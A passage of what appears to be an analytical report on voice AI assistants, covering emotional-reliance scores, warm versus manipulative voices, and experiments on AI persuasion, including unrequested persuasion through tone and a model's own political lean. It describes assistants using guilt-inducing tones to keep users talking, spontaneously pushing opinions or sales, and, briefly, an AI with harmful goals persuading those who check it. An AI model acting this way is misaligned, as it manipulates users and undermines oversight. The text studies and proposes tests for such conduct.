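If 20% stayed after the neutral reply and 25% after the disappointed one, the researchers would need about 1,100 goodbyes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the goodbyes are independent. ChatGPT's voice users probably produce that many in seconds. A company could run the same comparison with listening sounds such as "mhmm" switched on and off to see whether they make people stay longer or disclose more.

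Staying longer isn't always harmful, since a user might remember another question. The researchers should also ask volunteers the next day whether they were glad they stayed. If the disappointed voice keeps people talking and they regret it, that is good evidence of manipulation, and the developer should remove the voice.

### How reliance becomes a score

Developers mostly test the assistant's replies, because they can do this before release, without waiting months to see whether users change. OpenAI's emotional reliance score is the share of replies to difficult prompts that a grading model judges to be within policy.

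If the user says "You're the only one who understands me", a reply such as "I'm all you need" would presumably fail, while one that sympathized and asked about the user's family would pass. Developers can use the results to compare two versions of a model within hours and fix a problem before any user encounters it.

Training can change the score quickly. On a text-only test, ChatGPT's default model rose from 0.507 in August 2025 to 0.976 in October, after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model responded to people in distress. The starting score was low partly because OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. GPT-Live-1's lower score of 0.82 on recordings comes from a different set of prompts, so it doesn't show that the voice model is worse than the text model.

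#### What a single reply leaves out

A reply can pass the test even if it belongs to a harmful pattern. Suppose the assistant asks the widower every evening how his day went, listens patiently and wishes him good night. A grader would pass each of these replies. After six months he has stopped going to his card club because he would rather stay at home and talk to the assistant, though no single reply caused this.

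A score based on replies also can't show how failures are spread among users. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers and 1,000 of them encourage unhealthy attachment, for a score of 0.999. Those 1,000 answers might have gone to 1,000 people who each heard one, or to ten people who each heard 100. The second possibility is much more worrying, and Phang and colleagues' data suggest that emotional conversations are concentrated among a small number of people.

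Developers could add a second score that tracks, with consent, the share of users who spend more and more time talking to the assistant while reporting that they see less of their friends. This score would still need a comparison group, since a new mother or someone recovering from surgery might show the same pattern for reasons unrelated to the assistant. But it would measure something close to what the policy is meant to prevent.

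#### Monitoring after release

In its GPT-Live announcement, OpenAI promised to monitor emotional reliance, building on its work with MIT, but it didn't specify a measure or give a date for publishing results. The declines reported for GPT-Live-1.1 in October came from tests of its answers, so they can't show whether users have become more dependent since July.

Separate figures for heavy users would be useful, because an average that includes casual users would hide them. OpenAI could also compare people who moved from Advanced Voice Mode to GPT-Live at different times. If reliance rose only after each group switched, the new model would be a more likely cause than something that affected both groups at once, such as the season. The best time for this comparison was during the rollout, because most users are already on GPT-Live.

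### Should an assistant sound warm?

For some people, much of an assistant's usefulness comes from its warm voice. A woman who is losing her sight may find typing slow and an hour of a flat synthetic voice tiring. Someone awake at three in the morning with a sick child may have nobody to phone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, and making the companions less warm wouldn't give these teenagers a counsellor.

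Tone can also help an assistant do its job. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) cites research on emergency medical calls in which a caller's distress was associated with the patient's outcome, so considering it could improve decisions about who needs help first. An assistant that recognises distress but answers in a flat, impersonal voice would waste some of that ability.

However, a company can offer the same warm voice at any hour to people who are too lonely to want to hang up, and it may earn more when they stay. A human friend eventually gets tired, has problems of her own or tells the user that he is being unfair to his son. An always patient assistant lacks these limits unless its developer adds them. Shi and colleagues found that users may also come to prefer such an assistant for personal conversations.

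The trial evidence gives little support for making every assistant sound neutral. Outcomes were not significantly worse with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, and in the early analysis, long use of the neutral voice looked worse. A developer can be stricter about what the voice expresses. Sympathy ("That sounds like a horrible day") can comfort users without making them feel they owe the assistant anything. Claims that the assistant is lonely, hurt or waiting for the user make the user feel obliged, and a developer could forbid them in both words and tone.

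The assistant should also let people end the conversation. If the widower says good night at nine, it can reply very warmly, but it should say good night too.

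## Persuasion by voice, requested and unrequested

A voice assistant can change what people think or buy even if they feel no attachment to it. The operator may request this persuasion, as when a charity has an assistant phone past donors and ask them to give again. A user may also request it, as when she asks an assistant to talk her into going for a run.

An assistant can also persuade when nobody asked it to. A user who asks when the polls close might hear which candidate has the better tax plan. Someone who asks how to clean a mattress might get a sales pitch for a new one, and someone who says good night might be pressed to keep talking. This persuasion can be subtle. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes the psychologist Jacob Teeny, who imagines a chatbot answering a question about dinner by mentioning that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

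A developer can limit requested persuasion with rules for its customers, such as a ban on using the model for election campaigns. These rules don't affect persuasion the model produces without being asked, which the developer has to find by testing.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could shift people's hypothetical party preferences. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid tipping a close election. Some participants listened to a recording of either GPT-4o or a human, and others had a conversation with one of them.

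GPT-4o's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. The effects had almost disappeared by a second survey a week later, when OpenAI measured 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips, a slight shift in the opposite direction. The debriefing, in which participants heard clips supporting the other side, came after this survey, so it can't explain why the effects faded.

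Persuasion was then one of four categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for assessing severe risks before release. Using thresholds set in advance, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice "low" because it was less persuasive than a human. Its text narrowly reached "medium". GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. A model's overall rating was that of its highest-rated category, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall because of persuasion, although the other three categories were low.

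OpenAI measured the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text and voice with different questions and against different human benchmarks, so the two ratings don't show that it was more persuasive in writing than in speech. Suppose a human speaker shifts opinions by 10 points and a human-written article shifts them by 4. An AI voice with 65% of the speaker's effect would shift opinions by 6.5 points, and an AI article as persuasive as the human one would shift them by 4, so the voice would get the lower rating despite being more persuasive.

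The study also did not settle whether false claims are more convincing in speech, especially emotive speech, as the red teamers feared. Testing this would require presenting the same claims in an emotive voice, a flat voice and text.

### What typed persuasion suggests about speech

AI has become much more persuasive since 2024, but the strongest evidence comes from typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with laypeople, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Its earlier title, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, omitted the medium, but all the conversations were in text.

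Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. The researchers then let debaters practise against the AI and study their own transcripts. In another condition, they limited the AI's messages to about the length and speed of a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
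|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |

Once restricted, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This matters for speech because an AI takes longer to speak a reply than to write it, while a person can speak faster than they type. At 2.5 words a second, a 294-word reply from the AI takes about two minutes to say, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. The debater's 54 words took 95 seconds to type but take only 22 seconds to say.

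An AI can say less aloud than in writing, and word counts from experiments give a rough idea of the difference. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of spoken conversations that lasted about ten minutes and averaged 1,310 words, counting both speakers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the unrestricted AI alone wrote about 1,900 words per conversation.

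AI's lead over skilled people should therefore be smaller in speech, though it may not disappear. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to the number of checkable claims the AI made, and a model could still fit more facts than a person into the same number of words. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the restricted AI made about 12 per conversation and the coached debaters matched its effect with fewer than five.

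Experiments in *Voice Persuades* (2019) suggest that people can become more persuasive by deliberately changing how they speak. A speech model that controls its own tone might be able to do the same.

The results for professional fundraisers also call for caution. In typed conversations, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. The fundraisers had built their skills by talking to people, so typing probably put them at a disadvantage. A fair test of AI fundraising calls would have both the AI and the fundraisers use the phone.

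Typed persuasion also fades, but some of it can last for months. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

### Experiments with spoken AI

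*The Sound of Persuasion* reports the largest political experiment with AI phone calls, in which 4,300 people talked with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but some had a male-sounding voice and others a female-sounding one. Overall, the two groups of agents were equally persuasive. However, agents with female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, an effect not found for male-sounding voices.

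The agents' instructions were identical, so this difference probably came from how people reacted to the voice. A campaign that tested a female-sounding voice on one issue could therefore misjudge that voice's effect on another.

Context matters in sales calls too. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one, and statements worked better than questions. The voice's gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. The best choice also varied with the customer's gender and the product's price.

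A company could make its assistant's voice resemble the listener's. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* reports research finding that people are more easily persuaded by voices similar to their own. With a few seconds of a customer's speech, an assistant could shift its pitch and accent towards hers without copying her exactly, which a filter designed to catch clones might miss.

#### Voice compared with text

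Few studies have tested whether the same AI is more persuasive in speech or in text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes both. In four-turn conversations, AI persuaded people more than control conversations did, in text (32 people) and in audio (24 people).

With groups that small, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between text and audio only if it were at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is very large. The audio participants could also read a transcript during the conversation, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of speech. It shows that an AI can persuade people by text or audio, but not which is more persuasive.

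#### Reaching people by phone

Most of these experiments used participants who had agreed to take part, but a campaign has to get strangers to stay on the line. The evidence on recorded political calls is mixed. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* describes a trial in which recorded calls, which cost about five cents each, changed neither turnout nor vote choice. But Kling and Stratmann (2022), in *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls*, found that such calls increased turnout in a large field experiment.

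An AI caller can answer objections, which a recording can't, but it can only persuade people who pick up and listen. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which persuading voters with chatbots cost an estimated $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, though the traditional methods were easier to scale up. To estimate how AI calls would affect an election, researchers would need to call a random sample of voters and count everyone they called, including those who hang up immediately.

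### Persuasion that nobody requested

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for unrequested persuasion in everyday conversations. They used questions from Reddit to simulate users seeking information or advice from five text models. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies, including its own.

Gemini found at least one technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions. But the most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of the models' replies. A doctor who explains why a patient should finish her antibiotics also makes a logical appeal, so a developer that eliminated every technique on this list would have an assistant that couldn't give reasons.

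Counting techniques also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Frantzi and colleagues measured opinion change in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from "not gone far enough" (0) to "gone too far" (10). Most then discussed the question aloud with an AI, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to one. Everyone then answered again.

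The AI had one of three sets of instructions. Two told it to maintain a particular position if it was tenable, without telling it to persuade anyone. The third gave it no position.

| Position assigned to the AI | Shift compared with the control group | Conversations in which the AI offered new evidence | Conversations in which it engaged with the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
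| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

The AI therefore shifted opinions even when it had no assigned position. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.6 points, so the effect is probably real but could be tiny. Frantzi and colleagues attribute the shift to the model's own lean. That lean would also help explain why the model argued less well for the opposite position, often changing the subject when users disagreed.

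Other explanations are possible. Good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be harder to find, whatever the model's lean. Some participants may have given a more socially acceptable answer after talking to someone, even an AI. A group that discussed the question with a neutral human would have helped separate these explanations.

Participants were poor judges of the AI's influence. They found it about equally persuasive under all three instructions, although their opinions shifted more than twice as much under one instruction as under another. Flattery and agreement made the AI seem more persuasive but were not associated with larger changes of opinion. A developer that only asked users whether the assistant had tried to influence them could easily miss unrequested persuasion.

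The experiment shows less about whether tone persuades people. Although users could interrupt, the system was a cascade, in which GPT-4o chose the words and a separate speech synthesizer voiced them. A newer speech model might also influence people through its tone, and testing that requires a different experiment.

### A test for unrequested persuasion by tone

Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its high street to cars. A resident asks her voice assistant, "What are the two sides saying about the high street?" The assistant gives two arguments for each side, worded equally fairly. But it sounds bright and interested when it talks about safer streets, and slightly bored when it talks about the shopkeepers' worries about deliveries. A grader who saw only the transcript would rate the answer as balanced.

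A developer could first measure how often this happens by asking the assistant to describe both sides of hundreds of disputes. It could filter the recordings so that listeners hear the melody of the speech but not the words. Listeners would then rate how warm each half of an answer sounded, without knowing which side it described. If the assistant consistently sounded warmer about one side, regardless of which it described first, its tone would be biased.

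The next step would be to find out whether the tilt changes opinions. Volunteers would rate the street closure from 0 to 100, among questions on other subjects so that its purpose wasn't obvious. They would then get one of four versions of the same answer:

- the assistant's original recording
- a recording with the warm and bored tones swapped
- a recording in an even tone throughout
- the written text

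Afterwards, they would rate the closure again. The difference between the original and swapped recordings would show the effect of tone, since their words are identical. Comparing the even recording with the text would show whether speech itself makes a difference.

The effect of tone would probably be small, so the test would need enough people to detect it. The number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is about

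$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times \sigma^2 (1 - r^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinions and $r$ is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points and tone shifted them by 2, the test would need 2,450 people per group without the first survey. In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, the correlation was 0.94. With the same correlation here, about 290 people per group would be enough.

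The developer should also measure what people do, for instance by letting them sign a petition for either side, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. A second survey a month later would show whether any change lasted.

Recordings wouldn't show whether the assistant brings up the street closure unprompted, so volunteers would have live conversations about something practical, such as how to get a postal vote, and the developer would count how often the assistant added an opinion. The same method would work for sales pitches. A volunteer could ask how to fix a noisy washing machine, and the developer could check whether the assistant recommended buying a new one and whether the volunteer then preferred that to a repair.

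### Should developers track persuasion as a severe risk?

By the time OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026, it had dropped persuasion from its framework's tracked categories, and it published no measurement of how much the new voice could shift opinions.

OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework when it revised it in April 2025. It planned to handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only risks that meet criteria that include being able to cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and being immediate or irreversible. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

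There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. One conversation usually has a modest effect that mostly fades, and no single reply causes a catastrophe. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people may matter more than how persuasive each message is, and that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. It is also hard to set a threshold for an ability that helps charities as well as fraudsters, because distinguishing between them takes rules about use rather than a capability score.

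The case for repeating persuasion tests has become stronger since 2025. OpenAI's 2024 study found GPT-4o less persuasive than a person in speech and no better than professional writers overall in text. In 2026, AI beat elite debaters at persuasion in text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models from four companies outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. A developer that doesn't repeat its persuasion tests can't tell whether speech models have improved as much as text models.

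Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people largely couldn't tell them apart. Listeners may find it even harder, because they can't reread a spoken sentence or click on a source. In the same paper, the researchers raise the more serious possibility that an AI with harmful goals could persuade the people responsible for checking it. That could meet even a narrow definition of severe risk.

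Limits on political campaigning don't address unrequested persuasion. Rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, but a popular assistant with a consistent lean pushes all its users the same way. If an assistant with ten million users changed the vote of one user in 200, it would change 50,000 votes. No campaign would have broken a rule, and few users would have noticed.

OpenAI could measure this without restoring persuasion as a category that can block a release. It could repeat the 2024 study with each major voice model, add a condition in which the model is not told to persuade, and publish both results in the system card. OpenAI could then find and correct any lean before release.
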